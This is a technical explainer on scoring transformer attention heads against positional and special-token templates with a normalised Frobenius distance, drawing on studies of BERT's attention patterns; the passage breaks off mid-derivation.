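# Measuring how closely attention heads match positional and token-type templates

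## Attention heads, attention matrices and attention graphs

An attention head is one of the small repeated units inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind BERT, the GPT series and most other language models. For each token (a word or other piece of the text), the head computes weights over the tokens in the text. These weights determine how much each of them contributes to that token's next representation. The weights often form a simple pattern when laid out as a table. Some heads produce a stripe beside the diagonal because most of the weight for each word falls on the word before it. Others produce a single dark column because the weight for nearly every word falls on the same marker.

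Researchers idealise these shapes as templates, which are fixed tables of zeros and ones, and measure how far a real head's attention matrix is from each, usually with a normalised Frobenius distance that runs from 0 to 1. They have used these distances as inputs to detectors of machine-written text and to classifiers that separate acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. It is also tempting to infer a head's function from its distances, but that is harder to establish.

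### Tokens, layers and heads

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Google's model of the same name, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT's base size, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers that revise them in turn. Each layer has two parts. The attention part mixes the vectors, so that information from one position can reach another, and the second part processes each position separately.

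The recipe for the attention part comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned numbers, which yields three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To find the weight that token i places on token j, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add) and divides by the square root of their length, $d_k$. Without that division, long vectors tend to give very large products, and training slows down. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

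$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes token i's weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Token i "attends" to another token when it gives that token a sizeable weight. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) similarly describes a weight as how much one word counts in computing the next representation of another.

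A head's attention weights on one text form its attention matrix. Rows stand for the attending tokens and columns for the attended ones, so row i shows how token i spreads its attention. Every row sums to 1, but column sums are not fixed. Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, use the same layout and draw an arrow from i to j for the entry in row i, column j. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, draw arrows from the attended token to the attending one when they count edges and cycles, but list the cells of their templates in row-and-column order. Confusing the two conventions makes a previous-token head look like a next-token head.

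Each layer has several heads, each with its own learned matrices, so the same sentence can produce quite different attention weights in each head. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. BERT's base model has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total, and its large model has 24 layers of 16, or 384. The base model produces 144 attention matrices for each sentence, and their size depends on the sentence's length. Because each matrix depends on both the head and the text, a claim about the head alone needs evidence from many texts.

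The formula above has no term for word order. Vaswani and colleagues supplied this information by adding to each token's vector a position vector, which encodes the token's place in the text. They built the position vectors from sine and cosine waves so that the vector for a position k steps away would be a linear function of the current one, which they hoped would make relative positions easy to learn. BERT also adds a position vector to each token's vector. A head can therefore, in principle, put its attention weight on the previous token regardless of what the words are.

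### Attention both ways, and attention only backwards

In BERT, any token can attend to any other, to its left or right. This suits its training task, in which Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the text on both sides. A GPT-style model instead learns to predict the next token, which would be trivial if it could attend to that token. Such models therefore apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, making its weight exactly zero.

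The mask sets every cell above the diagonal of the attention matrix to zero, so a five-token text keeps 15 of its 25 cells. The first row keeps only one cell, so the first token attends to itself with weight 1 in every head. A next-token pattern cannot occur because all of its cells are masked. Some templates that researchers drew up for BERT therefore do not work for GPT-style models. This matters because GPT-style models are by far the most common type of modern large language model, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025).

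Both families also add special tokens that correspond to no word in the text. BERT's tokenizer puts [CLS] at the start of every input and [SEP] at the end. When the input is a pair, such as a question and a passage, it puts another [SEP] between the two parts. The final vector at [CLS] is meant to summarize the input for classification tasks, and [SEP] is meant to mark where a segment ends. GPT-style models commonly put a beginning-of-sequence token at the start of the input. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention went to this token for a typical prompt in Llama 405B, a large model from Meta. A token that receives this much attention but carries little relevant content is called an attention sink.

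*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tests whether the beginning-of-sequence marker or the first position attracts the attention weight. In three models whose tokenizers add this marker, it swaps the marker with the token in 16th place. (Two other models in the study have tokenizers that don't add one, so the swap doesn't apply to them.) A sink still formed at the marker in its new place. Another formed at the first position, which now held an ordinary token, though its strength varied from model to model. In BERT, [CLS] always comes first, so a dark column under it could reflect a preference for either the marker or the first position.

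### From matrix to graph

BERT's tokenizer turns the sentence "I love you" into five tokens, for which a head might produce the following matrix. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Attending token | [CLS] | I | love | you | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| I | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| love | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| you | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
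| [SEP] | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

An attention graph shows the same information using dots and arrows. Each token is a vertex, and each cell is a weighted directed edge from the row's token to the column's token. A cell on the main diagonal becomes a self-loop, an arrow from a token back to itself. Softmax never gives a permitted cell a weight of exactly zero, so the full graph of a BERT head has an edge for all 25 cells in this example and looks like a tangle whatever the head does.

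A threshold simplifies the graph by keeping only the edges whose weight reaches a chosen cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 0.2 keeps seven edges. A cut-off of 0.4 keeps five, which are the self-loop on [CLS] and an arrow from each later token to the one before it. At 0.5 the last two arrows disappear, leaving "you" and [SEP] unconnected. The same head therefore shows a complete previous-token pattern at 0.4 but only half of it at 0.5.

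Kushnareva and colleagues show the same thing with real weights from head 6 in layer 1 of BERT, using this same sentence. They ignore the direction of the arrows and leave out edges below 0.2, which gives six edges in one connected piece with two loops. A higher threshold splits the graph into two pieces and removes both loops, so only three edges can be left. Raising the threshold further removes all the edges and leaves five isolated tokens. They call the choice of a threshold "quite problematic" for this reason, and much of their method tracks how the graph changes over a series of thresholds so that they don't have to find a single right one.

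Fixed thresholds also cause a problem with longer texts. Since each row sums to 1, at most five edges can leave a token at a threshold of 0.2, and at most one at any threshold above 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.008, so its graph has no edges at any of these thresholds. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026), a method for detecting false statements in model output, instead keeps a top percentile of the weights, which adapts the cut-off to the text. But it first averages all the heads in a layer, so the resulting graph gives no information about any single head.

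Many studies make the graph undirected because their mathematical tools require it. *Geometry of Reason* (2026), for example, starts from a directed graph for each head and symmetrises it before computing anything. Perez and Reinauer try four rules for merging the weights of the two directions: the larger, the smaller, the product and the mean. Merging is a problem for template matching because an arrow from "love" to "I" and an arrow from "I" to "love" become the same edge. The previous-token and next-token patterns are then indistinguishable under any of the four rules.

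AlMarri (2026), in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, proves that averaging the two weights between each pair of tokens can hide the direction of attention. Suppose three tokens each attend equally to all three, with weights of one third. If the first token then moves a little weight from the third to the second, the second moves the same amount from the first to the third, and the third moves it from the second to the first, every row still sums to 1 and each pair of weights still averages one third. The undirected graph is unchanged, although attention now circulates in one direction. Comparing a head with a positional template therefore requires the directed graph.

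### The chain and the star

Two templates show the main shapes. On the same five tokens, in the same order down the rows and across the columns, they are:

```
            previous token       [CLS]
[CLS]       0  0  0  0  0        1  0  0  0  0
I           1  0  0  0  0        1  0  0  0  0
love        0  1  0  0  0        1  0  0  0  0
you         0  0  1  0  0        1  0  0  0  0
[SEP]       0  0  0  1  0        1  0  0  0  0
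```

The previous-token template is positional, meaning that it depends only on where tokens stand relative to one another. It is a diagonal stripe just below the main diagonal, and its graph is the chain [SEP] → you → love → I → [CLS], with four edges. Its top row is empty because nothing comes before [CLS], although the top row of a real attention matrix must still sum to 1. The [CLS] template is a token-type template, meaning that it depends on what the attended token is. It is a vertical stripe, and its graph is a star in which all five tokens point at [CLS], including a self-loop on [CLS]. The next-token template is a stripe just above the main diagonal, and the current-token template is the diagonal itself. Templates for attention to [SEP] or to punctuation have one column for each such token in the text. Most of these templates come from a 2019 study of BERT.

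Some real heads come close to these drawings. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) plots two BERT heads on the deliberately faulty sentence "There is snowing today." In head 11 of layer 1, where tokens attend to the next token, the strongest connections form a chain at a threshold of 0.1. In head 9 of layer 9, where tokens attend to [SEP], they form a star at a threshold of 0.5. The paper selected these two heads, out of 144, as illustrations and shows them on one short sentence. Measuring how close any head comes on any text requires a numerical score.

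The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which measures the size of the whole matrix as a single number. The symmetric difference of two sets of edges is the set of edges that occur in exactly one of them. When two graphs are written as matrices of zeros and ones, the Frobenius norm of the difference between the matrices is the square root of the number of edges in the symmetric difference. The chain and the star above share one edge, the arrow from "I" to [CLS], because [CLS] is both the special token and the token before "I". Three edges occur only in the chain and four only in the star, so the symmetric difference has seven edges. Subtracting one matrix from the other leaves seven entries equal to 1 or −1 and the rest zero, so the Frobenius norm of the difference is the square root of seven.

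A template-match score measures where a head's attention weights fall. It leaves out the value vectors, which determine what passes from one token to another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) show in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that separate sets of learned matrices determine which tokens a head moves information from and what information it moves. They also describe a case where the attention pattern alone would mislead. In small two-layer models, they found heads that continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Those heads depended on a previous-token head in the layer below, which had recorded at each position what came just before it. The lower head's matrix would be close to the previous-token template, but it would not show that the head helps detect repetition.

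## The 2019 studies of BERT that supplied the templates

Most of the templates come from Clark and colleagues, who in 2019 measured where each of the 144 heads in BERT's base model puts its attention. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) lists a 2018 study that had already distinguished attention to the token itself, to its neighbours and to the end of the sentence. Two other groups soon sorted BERT's attention, one by training an image classifier on pictures of attention matrices and the other by using a clustering algorithm to group the heads. All three methods find diagonal and vertical stripes, but their counts of the heads that have them differ, mainly because each method uses a different criterion.

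### Average attention

Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia. Each segment had at most 128 tokens from two consecutive paragraphs, and so contained two [SEP] tokens. They copied the layout of BERT's training data but masked no words. For each head, they averaged the share of attention that went to the previous, current and next token.

Four of BERT's 144 heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, one each in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8. Five put more than half on the next token, with two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6. These nine strongly positional heads make up about 6% of the total. Most heads put little attention on the current token, so the current-token template fits few of them.

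Special tokens receive far more of the attention. Heads in the early layers often attend to [CLS], those in the middle layers to [SEP], and those in the deep layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention goes to [SEP], whereas a head that spread its attention evenly over a 128-token segment would put 1/64 of it on the two [SEP] tokens. Clark and colleagues point out that [CLS] and [SEP] are present in every input and that training never masks them, while full stops and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the". They suspect that attending to [SEP] is a way for a head to do nothing.

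Several heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no single word typically gets more than 10% of it. The previous-token, next-token and special-token templates would all describe these heads poorly.

### Five classes of picture

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, treated each attention matrix as an image, which they called a self-attention map. They used versions of BERT-base that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on seven tasks from GLUE, a set of language tests that includes paraphrase detection and sentiment classification. After looking through many maps, they defined five classes. Vertical maps have dark columns, mainly under [CLS] and [SEP]. Diagonal maps have a stripe where tokens attend to the previous or next one, and Vertical+Diagonal maps have both. Block maps appear when the input has two sentences and the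 tokens in each attend to their own sentence. All other maps are Heterogeneous.

They labelled about 400 maps by hand, of which 30% were Vertical, and trained a convolutional neural network, a standard kind of image classifier, to reproduce the labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps. (F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of each class's members that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1.) The paper does not describe a separate test set, so the score may overstate how well the classifier works on new maps. They then applied the classifier to the maps from up to 1,000 examples per task.

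The Heterogeneous share ranged from 32% on MRPC, a set of paraphrases, to 61% on QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora. In both tasks the model judges whether two texts mean the same thing, so the kind of task alone cannot explain why one share is nearly twice the other. The four regular classes together make up the remaining 39% to 68%. The paper charts their separate shares without printing the percentages, but the researchers report in a summary republished by TOPBOTS that at least a third of BERT's heads simply attend to [SEP] and [CLS].

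Kovaleva and colleagues treated the Heterogeneous share as an upper bound on the share of heads that could capture linguistic structure beyond neighbours and separators. To check whether the vertical stripes might also have a linguistic meaning, they added up the attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words. A few heads did attend more to some of these after fine-tuning, but the amounts were negligible compared with the attention to [CLS] and [SEP]. This is fairly good evidence for including templates for the special tokens but not for, say, nouns.

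The class of an attention map also depends on what the map plots. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, trained a new classifier on the same 400 labelled maps and got an F1 score of 0.81. They then multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, because a large weight on a very short vector contributes little, and labelled 600 of the resulting maps. The new classifier was less accurate on these, at 0.74. Attention to special tokens shrank, and the share of Diagonal maps grew at the expense of Vertical+Diagonal ones. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) traces how much each original input token contributes at each position. In those maps the vertical and diagonal stripes fade, but the blocks remain visible in the first few layers. The vector at a position in a deep layer already mixes information from many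 tokens, so a head that attends to the previous position there uses information from more than the previous word.

### Related words are often neighbours

Kovaleva and colleagues also looked for heads that link nouns with pronouns, or verbs with their subjects. The candidates they found were also heads with diagonal attention maps. English often puts related words next to each other. In "dogs bark", for example, the verb's subject is also the previous token, so a head that always attends to the previous token will link the verb to its subject whether or not it responds to grammar.

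One remedy is to test only words that are not adjacent. For a separate experiment on semantic roles, such as who feels an emotion, Kovaleva and colleagues dropped all sentences in which the linked words were fewer than two tokens apart, which left 473 sentences. Two of the 144 heads stood out. Both connected "agitated" with "he" in "He was becoming agitated", which a previous-token head could not have done.

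Clark and colleagues instead compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each grammatical relation. The table gives some of their results for the best head on each relation, as percentages of words linked correctly.

| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Determiner ("the") to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
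| Verb particle ("up" in "give up") to its verb | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Noun modifier to the noun it modifies | 70.4 | 70.2 |

The particle head has the highest accuracy of the four, but a rule that always picks the previous word does nearly as well. The direct-object head is less accurate but much better evidence of sensitivity to grammar. No single head handled syntax as a whole. Across all relations, the best head linked 34.5% of words correctly, compared with 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) also found heads that track individual relations but none that parses whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline.

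In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) measured how many syntactic heads are also local. They called a head local if it favours tokens close to the current one, for instance within two places, and syntactic if it favours grammatically related tokens. Across four tasks, between 42.1% and 88.8% of the syntactic heads were also local, with a mean of 70.9%. A head with a small distance to a positional template may therefore still have a grammatical role, and one that scores well on a grammatical relation may only be attending to adjacent tokens. Distinguishing the two requires sentences in which the related word is not the neighbouring word.

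### Twenty-one numbers per head

Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, wanted to group heads without labelling any maps by hand. They described each head by 21 numbers. Four of these give the share of attention that goes to [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops, and one gives the share that each token keeps for itself. The other 16 record how far away the rest of the attention falls. For a text of L tokens, the method divides the possible distances into 16 windows and computes for window i:

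$$F(i) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{s=1}^{L} \; \sum_{t=iL/16}^{(i+1)L/16} a_{s,\,s \pm t}$$

Here s is the attending token and t is the distance to the attended one. The inner sum is the total weight that s places on tokens at those distances, and the outer sum averages this over the text. Attention to the special tokens (which for Guan and colleagues include the two punctuation marks) does not count towards the windows, so the 21 numbers add up to 1.

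The ± sign in the formula pools both directions, and in a 128-token text each window is eight tokens wide. A previous-token head, a next-token head and a head that attends evenly to everything within eight places would therefore all put their attention in the same window. The description separates near from far, a much coarser distinction than the positional templates make.

For each of the 384 heads in a BERT-large model, Guan and colleagues averaged these numbers over 1,000 samples from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. A two-dimensional plot of the results appeared to show four groups. They then applied k-means, an algorithm that assigns each head to the nearest of a preset number of cluster centres, then moves the centres and reassigns the heads until the assignments stop changing.

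| Cluster | Share of heads | Where the attention goes | Main layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26.04% | Distant tokens, with little on special tokens | Early |
| Diagonal | 25.56% | Nearby tokens, with some on special tokens | Almost all |
| Dense and vertical | 34.11% | Distant tokens and special tokens | Middle |
| Vertical | 13.28% | Mostly special tokens | Late |

The 25.56% printed for the diagonal cluster is probably a misprint, because the four printed shares add up to only 98.99%. The other three correspond to 100, 131 and 51 heads, which leaves 102 heads, or 26.56%, for the diagonal cluster.

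Guan and colleagues write that their clusters match the hand-made classes well. The match is good for the vertical cluster and reasonable for the diagonal one, though the diagonal cluster also contains some vertical stripes and so overlaps with Vertical+Diagonal. The other clusters match less well. None of the 21 numbers encodes sentence boundaries, so the method cannot directly identify Block maps. The dense heads have no obvious counterpart except Heterogeneous, the category for leftovers. The paper compares the two sets of descriptions but does not report how both methods classify the same heads. The shares of heads are not comparable, since one study used BERT-large and the other BERT-base.

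Although the clustering is called unsupervised, the clusters also depend on earlier findings. Guan and colleagues gave the special tokens their own features because previous work had found vertical stripes at those tokens. Heads devoted to verbs could not form their own cluster, because no feature measures attention to verbs.

They tested the clusters by refitting them ten times on random halves of the data, and between 94% and 96% of the assignments stayed the same, depending on the model. Dividing the heads into three or five clusters also gave stable results. They chose four because people could interpret them, so the stability does not show that BERT has four natural kinds of head.

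Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, used a similar method on models trained on proteins, whose tokens are amino acids. They chose the number of clusters with two standard statistical checks on how well the groups separate. Of 149 heads important for detecting repeated segments in one model, 99 attended to fixed relative positions, 43 attended more to particular amino acids, and seven linked matching positions in the two copies of a segment. The split between positional and token-type heads also appears in a model that has never processed English, although here too the researchers designed the features after inspecting the attention maps.

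### Cut-offs and mixed heads

Clark and colleagues' counts depend on the threshold. Their figure of nine positional heads uses an average attention of more than 50%, which is easy to understand but has no special justification. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models and called a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. A head that always gives 0.4 of its attention to the previous token and spreads the rest thinly passes this test but fails the 50% one. A head that puts all its weight on the previous token for 60% of words, and on some distant word for the others, passes the 50% test but fails Voita and colleagues'.

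The choice of test matters little for very clear-cut heads and mainly affects weaker ones. In all of Voita and colleagues' positional heads, the largest weight averaged more than 0.8. At most a tenth of the tokens can have their largest weight outside the favoured position, so that position must receive more than 0.7 on average, and every one of these heads would also pass the 50% test.

Pande and colleagues object to the variety of cut-offs and to the use of plain averages. In their data, a few texts with extreme scores could lift a head's average above the cut-off. They divide the average weight on a role's target tokens by the average weight on all tokens, so a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. They assign a head the role only if a statistical test on 1,000 texts shows that its mean score exceeds 3.

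The score puts all roles on one scale, but the threshold is still a choice, and sometimes a lenient one. In a text with two [SEP] tokens, a score of 3 requires less than 5% of the attention to fall on them if the text is 128 tokens long, and 30% if it is 20 tokens long. On average, 73% of heads qualified as delimiter heads, which favour [CLS] or [SEP], and only 9% had no role.

The image classifier's boundaries come from the 400 hand labels rather than an explicit cut-off, so it is hard to say how faint a stripe can be before a map stops being Diagonal. The classifier also labels one map at a time, so a head can be Diagonal on one text and Heterogeneous on another, and the study has no rule for combining these labels into a single type for the head. Clustering gives each head a single type, but that type depends on the other heads. Adding or removing heads moves the cluster centres and can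 change the type of a head whose own attention has not changed.

Both methods have trouble with mixed heads. The classifier's Vertical+Diagonal label covers both an even mixture and a nearly pure diagonal with a faint column. K-means must assign an in-between head to a single cluster. Pande and colleagues avoid this by testing each role separately, and in a model fine-tuned on question answering they found a head with eight of the nine roles they distinguished. Measuring a head's distance to each template has the same advantage, since a head can be moderately close to two templates.

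Averaging over texts also makes a head that switches between two patterns look the same as one that always blends them. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, addressed this by clustering each head's maps separately. They studied StarCoder2, a family of GPT-style models for writing code, and used a vision model to compress each map into a short list of numbers. Some heads produced several clusters. In the smallest model most heads had only a few, while the middle-sized one showed much more variety, particularly in its later layers. Katzy and colleagues also found square-shaped patterns that they had not seen in earlier work and that templates for neighbouring or special tokens would not detect. These patterns disappeared when they fed the model random tokens.

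## The normalised Frobenius distance and how it behaves

Kushnareva and colleagues wanted to train a simple classifier to tell human-written from machine-written text, so they needed numbers rather than the types that clustering and image classification produce. They measured the distance from each attention matrix to each of five templates, which gives 720 distances per text for the 144 heads of BERT's base model.

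They hypothesised that the presence or intensity of a pattern in a particular head "may carry essential linguistic information". They also compared the two main shapes to ways word meanings change. In a chain, each new sense grows out of the last, and in a star, several senses grow out of one central meaning. This analogy plays no part in the calculation.

### The formula

Let A be a head's attention matrix on a text, and T a template of the same size. The template distance is

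$$d(A,T) = \frac{\|A-T\|_F}{\sqrt{\|A\|_F^2 + \|T\|_F^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i,j}(a_{ij}-t_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i,j}(a_{ij}^2+t_{ij}^2)}}$$

The numerator is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two matrices. Without the denominator, a long text would tend to give larger distances than a short one because its matrix has more cells.

If the attention graph is unweighted, every entry of A is also 0 or 1, and counting edges is enough. Write E for the head's edges and E′ for the template's, with vertical bars for the number of edges in a set and △ for the symmetric difference:

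$$d = \sqrt{\frac{|E \,\triangle\, E'|}{|E|+|E'|}}$$

The table below gives the templates for a text of n tokens. Each pair lists the attending token's position first. The first five templates come from Kushnareva and colleagues. Cherniavskii and colleagues added the current-token template in 2022.

| Template | Cells equal to 1 | Number of such cells |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | (i+1, i), for i from 1 to n−1 | n−1 |
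| Next token | (i, i+1), for i from 1 to n−1 | n−1 |
| [CLS] | (i, 1), for every i | n |
| [SEP] | (i, s), for every i and every [SEP] position s | n for each [SEP] |
| Punctuation | (i, p), for every i and every comma or full stop position p | n for each mark |
| Current token | (i, i), for every i | n |

Kushnareva and colleagues take these patterns from Clark and colleagues and write that the vast majority of heads follow them. That claim is generous for the positional patterns, since only nine of the 144 heads put more than half of their attention on the previous or next token.

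### Overlap and sharpness

Multiplying out the square shows what the distance depends on. For each cell, $(a-t)^2 = a^2 + t^2 - 2at$. Adding up the first two terms over all cells gives the squared norms of the two matrices. In the last term, t is 1 on the cells that the template marks and 0 elsewhere, so the sum of the products is the total attention weight on the marked cells. Call this total m. Then

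$$d^2 = 1 - \frac{2m}{\|A\|_F^2 + \|T\|_F^2}$$

If the head puts no weight on the marked cells, m is 0 and the distance is 1. The distance can't exceed 1, because attention weights are never negative, and it is 0 only if the two matrices are identical.

The squared norm of T is the number of marked cells. The squared norm of A measures how sharp the attention is, and for real heads it falls between 1 and n. It equals n when every token puts all its weight on one other token, because each row then contributes 1. If every token spreads its weight evenly, each of the n² cells contributes 1/n², and the total is 1.

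Dividing m by n gives the overlap score, the share of the head's total attention that falls on the marked cells. Some software for GPT-style models reports a similar score. Guan and colleagues used such shares, without matrix norms, as the special-token features in their clustering. The template distance combines this share with the head's sharpness and the template's size.

For unweighted graphs, m is the number of edges that the head and the template have in common, and the squared norms are the two edge counts. The formula then becomes

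$$1 - d^2 = \frac{2\,|E \cap E'|}{|E|+|E'|}$$

The right-hand side is the Dice coefficient, a standard measure of the overlap between two sets. It is also the F1 score of the head's edges as predictions of the template's edges. Edges that are not in the template lower precision, missing template edges lower recall, and either increases the distance.

The square root makes the scale uneven. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 0.75, and a distance of 0.9 to one of 0.19. Two graphs can therefore share a good part of their edges and still have a large distance between them. On five tokens, the chain has four edges and the star has five. They share one, which gives a distance of 0.88. On 128 tokens they still share only one edge, and the distance is 0.996. No head can be very close to both templates on a text of that length. A head that gives half its attention to the previous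 token and half to [CLS] has a distance of about 0.58 from each.

### A worked example

Suppose that BERT processes "I love you", and that a head gives 0.8 of each token's attention to the previous token and 0.05 to each of the other four. [CLS] has no previous token, so assume its 0.8 goes to itself.

| Attending token | [CLS] | I | love | you | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
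| I | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| love | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| you | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| [SEP] | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The squared weights in each row sum to 0.64 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.65, so the squared norm of the matrix is 3.25. The previous-token template marks four cells, each with a weight of 0.8, so m is 3.2. The squared distance is 1 − 6.4/(3.25 + 4) = 0.117, and the distance is 0.34. For the other templates, only m and the cell count change. The last column gives the distances after thresholding the matrix at 0.5, which produces an unweighted graph with five edges.

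| Template | Marked cells | m | Distance | Distance after threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 3.20 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| [CLS] | 5 | 1.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Current token | 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| [SEP] | 5 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Next token | 4 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Punctuation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The previous-token template is clearly the closest. The [CLS] template comes second, although the head was not built to favour [CLS], because [CLS] is the token before "I" and also gives 0.8 of its attention to itself. This effect matters only in very short texts. If the head behaved the same way on 128 tokens, its distance to the [CLS] template would be 0.99.

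A distance of 0.34 may seem large for such a regular head, but most of it comes from the first row, which the previous-token template leaves empty. If a head gave all its weight to the previous token, and the first token gave all its weight to itself, the squared norm of A would be n, and both m and the template's cell count would be n − 1. The distance would then be

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n-1}}$$

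With five tokens, that is 0.33. The head in the example sends a fifth of its attention elsewhere, yet its distance is only 0.01 greater than for a head that attends only backward.

The first token's attention can affect the distance more than the attention of the other four. If the first token spread its weight evenly over all five tokens while the others attended perfectly to their predecessors, the distance would fall to 0.16, the lowest value possible at this length. In a GPT-style model, the first token always attends to itself with weight 1, so a perfect previous-token head always scores √(1/(2n−1)). The next-token template has the same problem in its last row.

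### How the threshold changes the result

In the worked example the threshold hardly matters, since every weight is either 0.8 or 0.05 and any cut-off between them keeps the same edges. The distances change a good deal with the threshold for the less regular head introduced earlier for the same sentence. That head gives weights of 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.45 to the previous token, while [CLS] gives 0.60 to itself.

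| Threshold | Edges kept | Distance to previous token | Distance to [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (weighted) | All 25 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At 0.4, the head has the same edges as a perfect previous-token head. At 0.6, only the two edges that point to [CLS] remain, and the [CLS] template becomes the closest. Labelling the head by its nearest template would therefore give it different names at 0.4 and 0.6, even though the text and weights are the same.

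Using a series of thresholds would give more information than using any single one. Kushnareva and colleagues define the intensity of a pattern as the threshold at which it appears, which suggests tracking a head's graph across thresholds. The weighted distance does not require a threshold, but it reduces the same information to one number.

When a threshold removes all of a head's edges, the distance to every non-empty template is 1. If the text also has no punctuation, the punctuation template is empty too, and the unweighted formula divides zero by zero, so a program must assign a value by convention.

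### The length of the text

Distances from texts of different lengths are only partly comparable, even though the denominator adjusts for the size of the matrices. The table shows the distances for four idealised heads as the text gets longer. In the second row, the first token gives its 80% to itself. In the second and third rows, each token spreads the rest of its attention evenly over the remaining tokens.

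| Head | Template | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention on the previous token, first token on itself | Previous token | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 80% on the previous token | Previous token | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 50% on [CLS] | [CLS] | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Attention spread evenly | [CLS] | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The positional heads move closer to their template, mainly because the mismatch in the first row counts for less among 127 other rows. A head with even attention moves away from the [CLS] template. For such a head, m and the squared norm of A are always 1, while the template has n marked cells, so the distance is √((n−1)/(n+1)). The head's attention is even at both lengths, so its lower distance of 0.82 on five tokens is due only to the shorter text.

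The distance for a head that gives a fixed, large share of its attention to [CLS] changes much less with text length, so scaling all distances by the same factor would not correct for length properly. A better check is to compare each head's distance with the distance that evenly spread attention, or a perfect match, would have on the same text.

Cutting texts to a common length removes much of the problem. Kushnareva and colleagues cut every text to 128 tokens. The average lengths in their three datasets ranged from 177 to 721 tokens, and in two of the datasets most texts were probably long enough to fill the limit. The Amazon reviews averaged just under 180 tokens with a standard deviation of about 170, which implies that many were shorter than 128. The human-written and machine-written reviews had nearly the same average length, so differences in length would mainly have added noise. Acceptability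 classifiers judge single sentences, which vary in length by a large factor and do not all reach a common limit. Cherniavskii and colleagues report that the number of nodes in the graph, and hence the length of the sentence, influenced their classifier.

### Templates with several columns

The [CLS] template marks one column, so each of its rows sums to 1, as a row of attention weights does, and a head can match it exactly. In a template that marks k columns, each row sums to k, so no head can match it exactly when k is greater than 1.

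Suppose that a head gives all its attention to the k marked columns and splits it evenly, so that each marked cell holds 1/k. Then m is n, the squared norm of A is n/k and the template has kn marked cells. The distance is

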